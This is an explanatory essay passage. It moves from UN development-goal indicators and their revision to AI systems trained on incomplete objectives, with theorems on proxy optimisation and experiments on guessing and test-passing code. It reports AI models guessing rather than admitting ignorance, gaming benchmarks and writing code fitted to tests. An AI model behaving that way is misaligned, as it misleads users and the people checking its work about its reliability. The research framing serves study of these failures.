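Much of this improvement in measurement is real. UN agencies and national statisticians developed new standards for measuring subjects such as violence against children and deaths in conflict. The UN's database had figures for about half of the indicators in 2016. By October 2025 it had some figures for 232 of the 234, according to the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal* (2025). This supports Fukuda-Parr and Yamin's argument that putting an unmeasured subject on the list can persuade governments to start measuring it.

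But new methods only partly explain why Tier III emptied. For 17 of the 20 indicators still there in December 2019, work had stalled or no agency had taken responsibility, so the expert group proposed to replace, revise or delete them.

Having some data is also a low standard, because a country needs at least two figures since 2015 to see a trend. IAEG-SDGs reports that coverage by this measure is below 30 per cent for the goals on gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice. Data on people with disabilities are especially scarce, although the SDGs include a promise to leave no one behind.

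One reason is a lack of money. A 2016 estimate put the cost of producing the Tier I and II indicators in 144 low and middle-income countries at $2.8 to $3 billion a year, and most of the extra funding that statisticians expected never arrived. Another reason is that some governments told their statisticians on the expert group to oppose indicators the governments considered sensitive.

There is too little data to assess progress on 30 of the 169 targets. Poor data kept many subjects off the list in 2001, and although such subjects can now be included, nobody can show that a government is failing to make progress on them.

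### How the UN revises the indicators

Unlike the MDGs, the SDGs came with a timetable for revising their indicators. The expert group can propose small refinements every year, and it carried out comprehensive reviews in 2020 and 2025. The UN Statistical Commission decides whether to adopt the changes. The statisticians can't alter the goals or targets, which governments negotiated.

The table combines the group's 2019 report with the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024).

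| | 2020 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 251 | 68 |
| Proposals put to public consultation | 53 | 15 |
| Indicators replaced | 14 | 2 |
| Indicators revised | 8 | 6 |
| Indicators added | 8 | 3 |
| Indicators deleted | 6 | 0 |
| Total afterwards | 231 | 234 |

One of the six deletions in 2020 removed only part of an indicator, the part on the development of children under two.

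An indicator could change if it fitted its target badly, missed something crucial or, in 2020, if work on its method had stalled. In both reviews the group aimed to keep the list about the same size, because countries had already invested in measuring what was on it. IISD's *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators* (2020) confirms that the Commission approved the first set of changes.

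Until the 2020 review, the climate goal had no indicator for total greenhouse gas emissions. One of its main indicators counted the countries that had adopted climate plans, but a country can adopt a plan while its emissions rise. The review also added an indicator for school completion to the target on primary and secondary education, whose only indicator had measured proficiency in reading and mathematics. The MDGs had measured completion but not learning.

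Other changes narrowed what the UN measures:

| Target | Earlier indicator | Later indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable tourism that creates jobs | Share of tourism jobs that are in sustainable tourism (deleted in 2020) | People employed in tourism (added in 2025) |
| Helping the least developed countries build sustainable, resilient buildings with local materials | Share of financial support that goes to such buildings (deleted in 2020) | Aid and other official finance for urban infrastructure (added in 2025) |
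| Literacy and numeracy | Share of people who reach a set level in each | Literacy rate (from 2025) |

A country can now do well on the tourism indicator by building large hotels along its beaches. UN Tourism, the agency that proposed the indicator, argued that jobs are an important part of sustainable tourism, that they support local culture, and that the data exist. These are reasonable arguments for the indicator, but the indicator no longer tracks whether tourism is sustainable. The target on buildings had no indicator for five years. The change to the literacy target removes numeracy and brings back a measure much like the one in the MDGs.

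The rules for the 2025 review also favoured subjects already on the list. A new indicator needed an agreed method and data covering at least 40 per cent of countries and people across the relevant regions. The group separately examined existing indicators that had no data or less than 30 per cent coverage, and recommended keeping them. It warned that if data for these indicators do not improve by 2030, the reason may be that countries don't consider them a priority or find them too costly to compile. Requiring data spares statisticians new burdens, but it brings back the rule that kept unmeasured subjects off the list in 2001.

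During the first review, the campaign network Social Watch complained in *Global Indicator Framework for SDGs* that outsiders had many chances to comment but could not easily see how the group made its decisions. In the second review, the group gave reasons for the proposals it left out of the consultation.

### Progress by 2026

The latest official figures are in the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026). It gives these results for the 139 targets with enough data:

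| Assessment | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| On track | 15% |
| Moderate progress | 21% |
| Marginal progress | 32% |
| No progress | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

About 21 of the full 169 targets, or 12 per cent, are therefore on track. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network, separately projects that the world will meet 16 per cent of targets by the deadline, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

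These percentages are inexact. Most SDG targets state no quantity to reach, so for many of the 139, somebody had to decide what counts as on track. IAEG-SDGs acknowledges that there is no common method and that organisations reach different results.

Between 2015 and 2023, the share of people with at least one kind of social protection, such as a pension or child benefit, rose from 43 to 52 per cent. New HIV infections fell by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Over the same period, undernourishment rose from 7.7 to 8.2 per cent of the world's population, and malaria cases rose from 59 to 64 per 1,000 people at risk.

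Both lists included child and maternal deaths, so these are useful for comparing the two. The world's under-five death rate fell by 13 per cent between 2015 and 2024, or about 1.5 per cent a year. In low-income countries as a group, it had fallen by 3.7 per cent a year under the MDGs. The maternal mortality ratio fell from 228 to 197 deaths per 100,000 births between 2015 and 2023, or about 1.8 per cent a year. To reach the target of 70 by 2030, it would have to fall by almost 15 per cent a year.

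One would expect a slowdown if the longer list had spread effort too thinly. But the comparison is rough, since one child mortality figure covers the whole world and the other only low-income countries. By 2024, 134 countries had already met the child mortality target, and the remaining deaths may be harder to prevent. It is also unclear how much the MDGs contributed to the earlier, faster progress.

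### Shocks or a badly designed list?

The SDG period has also been much unluckier than the MDG period. Extreme poverty fell from nearly 14 per cent of the world's population in 2015 to about 11 per cent in 2019. It jumped during the pandemic and began falling again in 2022, and the UN estimates it at 10 per cent for 2026. Three-quarters of the improvement therefore came in the first four years. The pandemic would probably have caused similar reversals under a shorter list of goals.

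Debt and conflict have made matters worse. By 2024, low and middle-income countries owed foreign creditors a record $8.9 trillion, and servicing these debts takes money that governments could spend on clinics and schools. Aid fell by 6.1 per cent in 2024 and by 23.1 per cent in 2025, to about 28 per cent below its 2023 level. These cuts threaten future progress but explain little of the results so far. The maternal mortality figure, for example, is for 2023, before the cuts began.

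The shocks also don't explain why the goals had so little effect on policy. The review of 3,000 studies did not cover the pandemic's effects, and most of the research in it describes earlier years, when governments were already using the SDGs mainly to talk about what they planned to do anyway. The review is good evidence that the list had little influence, but it doesn't show that the list's length was the reason. The SDGs are voluntary, and a short voluntary list might have had just as little influence on governments that disagreed with it.

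The SDGs do not rank their goals, and the aid cuts make this weakness more serious. Donors had less need to choose between causes while aid was growing, but shrinking budgets force them to choose.

Listing more causes seems to have improved the data on those causes much more than the policies that address them. There is no good evidence that the SDGs drew effort away from anything, which is unsurprising because the list changed so few budgets. Environmental goals seem to have been neglected long before the SDGs.

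### What follows in 2030

Formal UN talks on a successor to the SDGs will begin in 2027, alongside a change of Secretary-General, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026*. Bonaccorsi and Wagner, of the policy institute IISD, link the debate to a high-level meeting required by the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in 2024. The talks may be harder than those before 2015. Most governments still support the SDGs, but SDSN reports that a few, most notably the United States, now actively oppose them.

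The statisticians want to keep the SDGs but simplify them. IAEG-SDGs argues that 169 targets "risked diluting attention", and recommends fewer targets, with numbers to measure progress against. It also suggests a small core set of indicators for comparing countries, with separate sets for particular subjects and regions. It proposes that statisticians join the negotiations from the start, because last time governments agreed the targets first and left nine months to devise a framework for measuring them.

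Statisticians' complaint about vague targets is well supported, though they also naturally prefer a short list because they do much of the work a long one requires. The harder problem is that if governments and donors judge countries only by the core indicators, subjects in the other sets could become the neglected ones.

An article in *Science* argues that more goals, new targets or later deadlines are unlikely to be enough on their own, according to SEI, an environmental research institute in Stockholm. The article calls for more clarity about who is supposed to act and why they would. This fits the evidence from the SDGs, which gave governments many objectives but few new reasons to pursue them.

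Global Issues' *Towards a Human rights-Centred, Transformative Agenda Beyond 2030* (2026), an opinion article, suggests attaching the next development agenda to the UN Human Rights Council, which already has procedures for reviewing governments. Almost every country has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so the next goals could rest partly on obligations governments have already accepted. But governments that resist scrutiny of their human rights record would have more reason to oppose the whole agenda.

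The Pact for the Future also calls for measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. GDP leaves out unpaid care, for example, and does not subtract the damage that pollution does. Governments had already asked for broader measures at Rio+20 in 2012. The UN Statistical Commission set up a group to work on them in 2013, and the group became heavily involved in preparing the SDGs, for which it compiled 304 provisional indicators. Politicians might give a few headline numbers some of the attention they now give GDP, which they cannot do for 234 indicators, but whoever picks those numbers will again have to decide what to leave out.

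## AI given an incomplete objective: theory and predictions

Like the officials who drew up the UN lists, the designers of an AI system can write down only part of what they want. The objective they give the system is therefore a proxy that leaves out some of the things people value. Theorists who have studied what a capable system does with such an objective reach gloomier conclusions than the evidence on the MDGs would suggest, partly because they assume a system that pursues its list much harder than any government did.

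### How training raises a score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, and a program, a person or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many adjustments, the model scores well on the kinds of questions it has practised.

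Qualities that the score ignores can change too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that these changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any trait that one can judge from the answer alone, a training step changes the average level by

change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability, and negative if they tend to lose it.

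Suppose half of a model's answers are right. It admits doubt in 20 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, or 40 per cent overall. A training step then makes each right answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of answers that admit doubt falls to 36 per cent, even though the training did not penalise doubt itself.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in a small artificial setting with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward the same and varied the correlation between an unrewarded trait and the rewarded quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. This account does not depend on a budget, which matters when comparing a model with a government.

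### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an AI system given an incomplete objective. In the model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum level. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the system's objective, and the system then keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as possible.

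Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers list only revenue and engagement.

By Theorem 1, if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. An omitted attribute uses resources and adds nothing to the score, so the system will reduce it even without any hostility to it.

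Theorem 1 does not show that people end up worse off, because the gains on the list might outweigh the losses. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the losses win:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level of value one cares to name. Diminishing benefits or rising costs for each attribute can produce this.
- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

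If both conditions hold, the system eventually pushes the world's value below any given level, however low. This is true of every incomplete list, so choosing the attributes more cleverly doesn't help. If the first condition fails, at least one incomplete objective avoids this result.

The theorem's result depends heavily on the condition on floors. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) points out that the theorem shows pursuing the list would be disastrous if the floors were low, and they might not be. Neth also objects that the first condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although a bad objective can plainly do harm even when such a limit exists.

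Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", is easier to accept. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that a system that reaches its final state leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but not that the loss is unlimited.

### A list that goes stale

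Suppose none of the platform's four attributes can fall below zero, their squares can sum to at most 100, and total value is the sum of the attributes. The two listed attributes start at 2 each and the two omitted ones at 6.78 each, which uses all the resources. The system raises the listed attributes equally and takes the resources it needs equally from the omitted ones.

| Each listed attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score (sum of listed pair) | Total value |
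|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The list was right at first because revenue and engagement were what the platform most lacked, and raising them by one unit lowered the omitted pair by only about 0.3 units. By the time all four attributes stood at 5, following the list had removed that shortage. The exchange was now one for one, so further trades could bring no overall gain. The system kept following the same list and made things worse.

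Most of the harm comes very late. As the score rises from 13.6 to 14.1, a gain of about 4 per cent, total value falls by 3.4, more than all the earlier progress added. A designer who watched only the score would see slow, steady improvement throughout.

The starting point also matters. This example barely meets Neth's condition. With one omitted attribute at zero, the other three can reach at most 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, just below the initial 17.6. But if all four attributes had started at 3, with resources lying idle, total value would have risen from 12 to 14.1 even if the system had run to the end. An incomplete list is less dangerous where conditions are far below what they could be, as child survival was in many poor countries in 2000.

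### Revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "sensitivity" to mean how much total value rises when slightly more resources go into an attribute. The formula is (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), where U is total value, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. In the example, sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ), so it is 0.25 for an attribute at 2 and 0.07 for one at 6.78. At the start, a small addition of resources therefore added more than three times as much value in the listed pair as in the other pair. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1.

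Theorem 3 shows that if a designer lists the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any efficient rise in the score also raises total value, within some distance of the starting point. "Efficient" means that the system wastes nothing and cuts an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one. Without this assumption, a system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the list. Proposition 3 shows that the only safe choice would then be to switch the system off immediately.

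Proposition 4 turns this into a procedure. The designer lists the attributes whose improvement would currently add the most value, lets the system run, and then draws up a new list by the same test. Every round brings an improvement if the system cannot change things too much between revisions, so a faster system needs more frequent revisions. The main MDG list, by contrast, changed little in 15 years, though slow-moving governments would need fewer revisions.

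Late revision can still help if the damage is reversible. If the designer first checks when the listed attributes are at 6.5, the omitted ones have fallen to 2.8 and have the higher sensitivity. Swapping the lists then moves the system back toward 20. The model assumes that attributes recover as easily as they fall, which is optimistic for a community's well-being.

The procedure can also stop before reaching the best outcome. Suppose three attributes are at 4 and the fourth is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. The designer can list only two of the three low attributes, so the system might take resources from the unlisted low one instead of from the fourth.

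Neth mainly objects that the procedure assumes knowledge the designer lacks. Any attribute may need to go on the list at some point, so the designer must be able to measure all of them, and working out their sensitivities requires knowing how much each contributes to total value. Designers use incomplete lists because they cannot do these things. Neth suggests instead running the system, stopping it if things seem to be getting worse overall, and then trying to write a better objective. This requires less knowledge, but harm may appear late or have another cause. Researchers still disagree about what the MDGs changed, so it can be hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether a list made things worse.

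### Holding the rest fixed, or capping the reward

Another remedy is to forbid the system to change anything not on its list. Proposition 2 shows that any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a gain in total value, since nothing else has changed. In the four-attribute example, however, this rule allows no improvement. With the two omitted attributes fixed at 6.78, the two listed ones cannot exceed 2 each, so total value stays at 17.6. The rule helps only where resources are idle or the system can make better use of what the listed attributes already have. It is also hard to enforce, because the system would have to avoid changing many things that nobody has written down.

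Combining the two remedies works better in theory. Under Proposition 5, the designer lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, fixes all the others, and repeats. With three attributes at 4 and one at 7.2, the designer would list the high attribute and one of the low ones. The system would then bring both to 5.8, raising total value from 19.2 to 19.7, and further rounds would raise the total to 20. The combination has the practical difficulties of both remedies.

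Designers can also stop rewarding a listed attribute once there is enough of it. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes giving each requirement its own threshold, beyond which further improvement is not rewarded. Its example is a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers, which could improve its average score by matching routine driving more closely while getting worse at rare hazards. With a threshold for routine driving and a separate requirement on hazards, better imitation can no longer make up for collisions. In the four-attribute example, a cap of 5 on each listed attribute would remove any reason to go past the best point, but someone would still have to know that 5 was the right cap.

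### When every attribute is on the list

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that listing everything people value is not enough to avoid these problems. It assumes that training has produced an objective that rises with every attribute people value, and that this objective can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

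Their Theorem 6.1 concerns states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If people would find one of these states terrible, some objective of this kind would lead a powerful enough system to it. For example, a restaurant's AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction could still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

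Under the theorem, the platform could end up with a worse outcome than any in the table. If the system puts all the resources into one attribute, that attribute reaches 10 and the others fall to zero, so total value is 10. But that would take an extreme error. A system that gave the revenue and engagement pair three times the weight of the other pair would settle at 6.7 for each attribute in the first pair and 2.2 for each in the second, for a total of 17.9. Leaving out the second pair gives a total of 14.1, so in this example even a badly wrong weight is much better than no weight.

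That result depends on the curved limit on resources, which means each further gain in an attribute takes more resources than the last. If attributes traded off at a constant rate, a system with fixed weights would put all its resources into whichever attribute raised the score most per unit of resources, even if the difference in weights was tiny.

Cross and colleagues prove that harmful objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They say that estimating this likelihood would require assumptions about which objectives training favours, and their model makes none. Their proof is still a reason not to treat a complete list as a guarantee of safety.

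A complete list may also be impossible. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) considers AI agents that use tools such as search engines and code editors. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that can affect one another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 20 tools give at least 210. Wang and Huang expect spending on evaluation to grow more slowly than the number of things to check, so the share of behaviour that anyone checks would shrink as agents gained tools.

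Lengthening the list may itself cause a problem. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to earn reward, rather than just behave in ways that happen to earn it. Such a model might do well on every listed item and have no reason to do well on anything else. This is a hypothesis, but researchers are developing ways to test such ideas. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

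### What the development record predicts

The development record concerns people and governments, so applying it to AI is a matter of inference. It suggests three things to look for.

**Neglect of unmeasured work should grow with the pressure to score well.** The SDGs put little pressure on governments, changed few budgets and have not clearly crowded anything out. The British doctors' scheme provided up to a quarter of practices' income, and unrewarded care fell slightly behind its earlier trend. These cases are too different to establish a pattern by themselves, but the multitask model also predicts that a larger bonus for one task takes more effort from a competing one.

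Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about capability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, a very capable system that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount makes it useful. They note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been benign.

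This suggests that qualities omitted from an AI's objective may hold steady or even improve early in training and decline only later. A developer who checked them only once, near the start, could miss the decline. Neth gives two reasons to expect incomplete measures to cause more trouble in AI than elsewhere: training applies a great deal of pressure to score well on the measure, and one system may serve an enormous number of people.

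**Tasks left off a target list should be neglected most where they compete with listed tasks, and may not be neglected at all where skills transfer.** HIV programmes seem to have reduced childhood immunisation where health workers were scarcest, but may have improved blood testing in pregnancy. In Lesotho, more primary schooling led to more secondary schooling some years later. By analogy, rewarding a model for thoroughness should make its answers less concise, because fuller answers take more words. Rewarding it for careful mathematics might also improve its legal reasoning, even if no one scored that.

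Wang and Huang make the much stronger claim that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation misses. They assume that the agent has a fixed total amount of effort and that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so every quality competes with every other. These assumptions build in most of the conclusion. They accept that neglect would be milder where work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

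**Neglect should be milder where the agent answers to something besides the list.** Primary schooling pulled ahead of secondary schooling less in democracies and in countries with greater transparency, though this may partly reflect their wealth. Wang and Huang's model represents similar accountability through λ, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers really want, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives an unmeasured quality only 1 − λ of its proper weight.

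Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but the evaluation measures only one of them and gives it its proper weight. Suppose also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The unmeasured quality then gets half of the effort when λ is 0, 20 per cent when λ is 0.5, and 1 per cent when λ is 0.9. For a language model, the counterweight might be habits it picked up from human writing before anyone began scoring its answers. The development record cannot show whether those habits survive long training, so experiments are needed to find out.

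### Where the comparison may fail

A government has a fixed budget, so money it spends on a primary teacher cannot also pay a nurse. A model is not limited in this way, because it can get better at arithmetic without using up anything it needs for politeness. Developers can also train it for longer or build a larger one, so many abilities can improve together. This removes the main reason to expect omitted qualities to fall to their minimum.

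AI models do face some fixed budgets, such as the length of an answand the computing available for a task. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides a firm's fixed computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task with its own score. The argument from scarcity applies directly to cases like these. Elsewhere, the effect on an omitted quality depends on whether it tends to appear in high-scoring answers, as in Soubki and colleagues' account. A quality can then decline without any scarcity, or persist or improve under heavy pressure, so finding neglect in a trained model would not show that the economists' explanation is correct.

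Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems also describe a system that acts on the world and can reallocate everything in it. That fits a recommendation algorithm or an autonomous agent better than a chatbot whose users decide what to do with each answer. The theorems describe where the process ends but, as Neth notes, not how long it takes, and a system that people replace every few months may never get close to that end.

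Another difference makes the development record too reassuring as a guide to AI training. Governments have their own priorities and can ignore a target list, as many did with the SDGs. Training changes the model itself, and the model cannot opt out. Even if the MDGs did little harm because governments largely ignored them, training could still do harm because it reliably changes behaviour. The three predictions therefore rest more on economic theory than on the development evidence, which is disputed and mostly concerns weak incentives.

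Unlike the UN, AI developers can train two copies of a model, one with an item in its objective and one without, and compare them on qualities that neither objective included. They can also go back to an earlier version if the new one is worse, whereas governments cannot redo a generation's schooling.

What such tests can establish depends on what the testers think to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose checking a model against requirements that were not used in its training. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate the gap between the model's performance on old and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, where 1 is the worst possible violation. The method also assumes that testers can draw the new requirements at random from everything people want of the system, which would require a complete list that nobody has.

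## AI models trained on ratings, tests and rubrics: what they neglect

Theory and the development record suggest that a model trained on a score will neglect qualities the score omits, mostly where they compete with scored ones. Current models often guess when they do not know the answer, write code that works but is unfit to use, and produce work that an employer would not accept. These gaps fit the prediction, but training on the score may not have caused them, because the unscored qualities may simply be harder to learn. Experiments that compare differently trained copies of one model give stronger evidence, though the ones described here used much smaller models than today's best.

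### Admitting ignorance

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring rewards guessing. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so a model that admits every doubt will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Giving the model a search engine does not change this, because guessing still earns more points on average whenever the search fails.

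Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, another language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may lead it to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Some false answers originate before any scoring, when a model learns to predict text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring then gives developers little reason to train the model to admit what it doesn't know.

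Guessing can be gaming or neglect, depending on the test. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest. On a test with four options per question, it scores about 70 instead of 60, and the extra 10 points are gaming because they reflect no knowledge. If the questions ask for birthdays, guessing adds only about 0.1 points, so the score is almost accurate. The problem is then neglect, because nearly 40 of every 100 answers are false and users can't tell this from the score.

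Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80 per cent sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. At 95 per cent, its expected score is 0.5, so it should answer. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because one extra test of honesty would count for little against many tests that reward guessing.

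Knowing which answer scores best does not establish how far training moves a model toward guessing. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They rewarded models for solving maths problems, then gave them problems with no answer, such as ones missing a key number. In some cases, the training cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80 per cent. When 10 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable and models were rewarded for recognising this, they regained much of the lost caution with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. The benefit extended to factual questions outside mathematics.

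Mehul Damani and colleagues changed the reward instead of the questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and also states its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence accurately. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the new reward. The two versions answered about equally many questions correctly.

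Both experiments show that right-or-wrong training caused neglect, since the copies differed only in what the training rewarded or included. They also show that adding candour about doubt to the objective corrected the neglect with very little loss of accuracy, because the two goals hardly conflicted in these models.

### Why some models guess far more than others

The largest public comparison of how often AI models guess comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests them. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score penalizes a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

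Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. The other figures in the table are from Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026.

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Google | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
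| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The comparison is rough, because the firm has revised the test since 2025 and did not run every model at the same effort setting. A low rate also does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The number of false answers depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly, as well as how often it guesses at the rest. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and gives false answers to 59 per cent of the rest, about 18 per cent of all its responses are false. If it answers only 40 per cent correctly, with the same rate on the rest, the figure is about 35 per cent.

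Guessing rates most likely vary because developers differ in how much their training rewards models for not guessing. The rate for Google's models fell by more than 80 points in about a year, which is hard to explain without a deliberate change. General ability does not explain the variation, since Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra are both among the strongest models available. A trade-off with knowledge does not explain it either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

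All these companies compete on much the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone cannot determine how much a model guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that separate tests of honesty are not enough. That seems too pessimistic in Google's case, though it fits the models that still guess about half the time. AA-Omniscience may have caused the improvement by adding an omitted quality to the list of targets, but the only evidence for that is the timing. The gains are also not secure, since Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than the earlier Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

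### Code that passes its tests

Software is easy to score automatically because a developer can run the code against tests. The people who maintain a project also want code they can read, change later and keep consistent with the rest of the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with manual review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran the projects' tests on the agents' code. It also reviewed one attempt at each task by hand to judge whether a maintainer could merge the code, meaning accept it into the project, without substantial extra work. Agents built on models from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood. Common faults were too few tests, poor formatting and low general quality. METR warned that the sample was too small for the exact figures to be reliable.

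METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a later, larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that an agent passes if its code passes the project's tests. According to the summary on daily.dev, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The share they would have merged was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. They also reviewed human-written changes, which METR used to adjust for inconsistency in their judgements. After that adjustment, the agents did about half as well as the benchmark suggested.

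The maintainers rejected code for different kinds of reasons. Some code worked but was untidy, which is a sign of neglect because the tests never measured tidiness. Other code passed the tests but failed at its main task or broke something else, which means the tests were too narrow. Such a failure counts as gaming only if the agent fitted its code to the tests without solving the problem, and it is impossible to tell from the merge rates alone how often that happened.

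METR's studies also do not show that training on tests made the code worse. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality and style problems. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback. If a sentence in the instructions is enough to get tidy code, the model still has the skill, just as the British doctors who recorded fewer measurements for unrewarded conditions still knew how to take them. The fault then lies in a request that did not mention tidiness.

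The coding company Cognition has since built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines tests the agent cannot see with a rubric, a list of criteria the maintainer wrote. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover whether the change works, breaks nothing, is clean and follows the project's conventions.

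Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. The following month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on it, the best result in the company's own comparison. FrontierCode's tasks are meant to be hard, so the score does not mean that half of the model's everyday code is unfit to merge. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, says it has too little information to judge FrontierCode 1.1.

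FrontierCode lists several qualities that were previously omitted, which gives developers a reason to work on them. It will also become less useful as an independent check once developers train models to do well on it. A rubric applied when the agent submits its code still cannot measure how easily someone can change that code two years later.

### Professional work graded by hand

Epoch AI also tests models on its own employees' work. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the work to the standards they would apply to a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work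 on every task.

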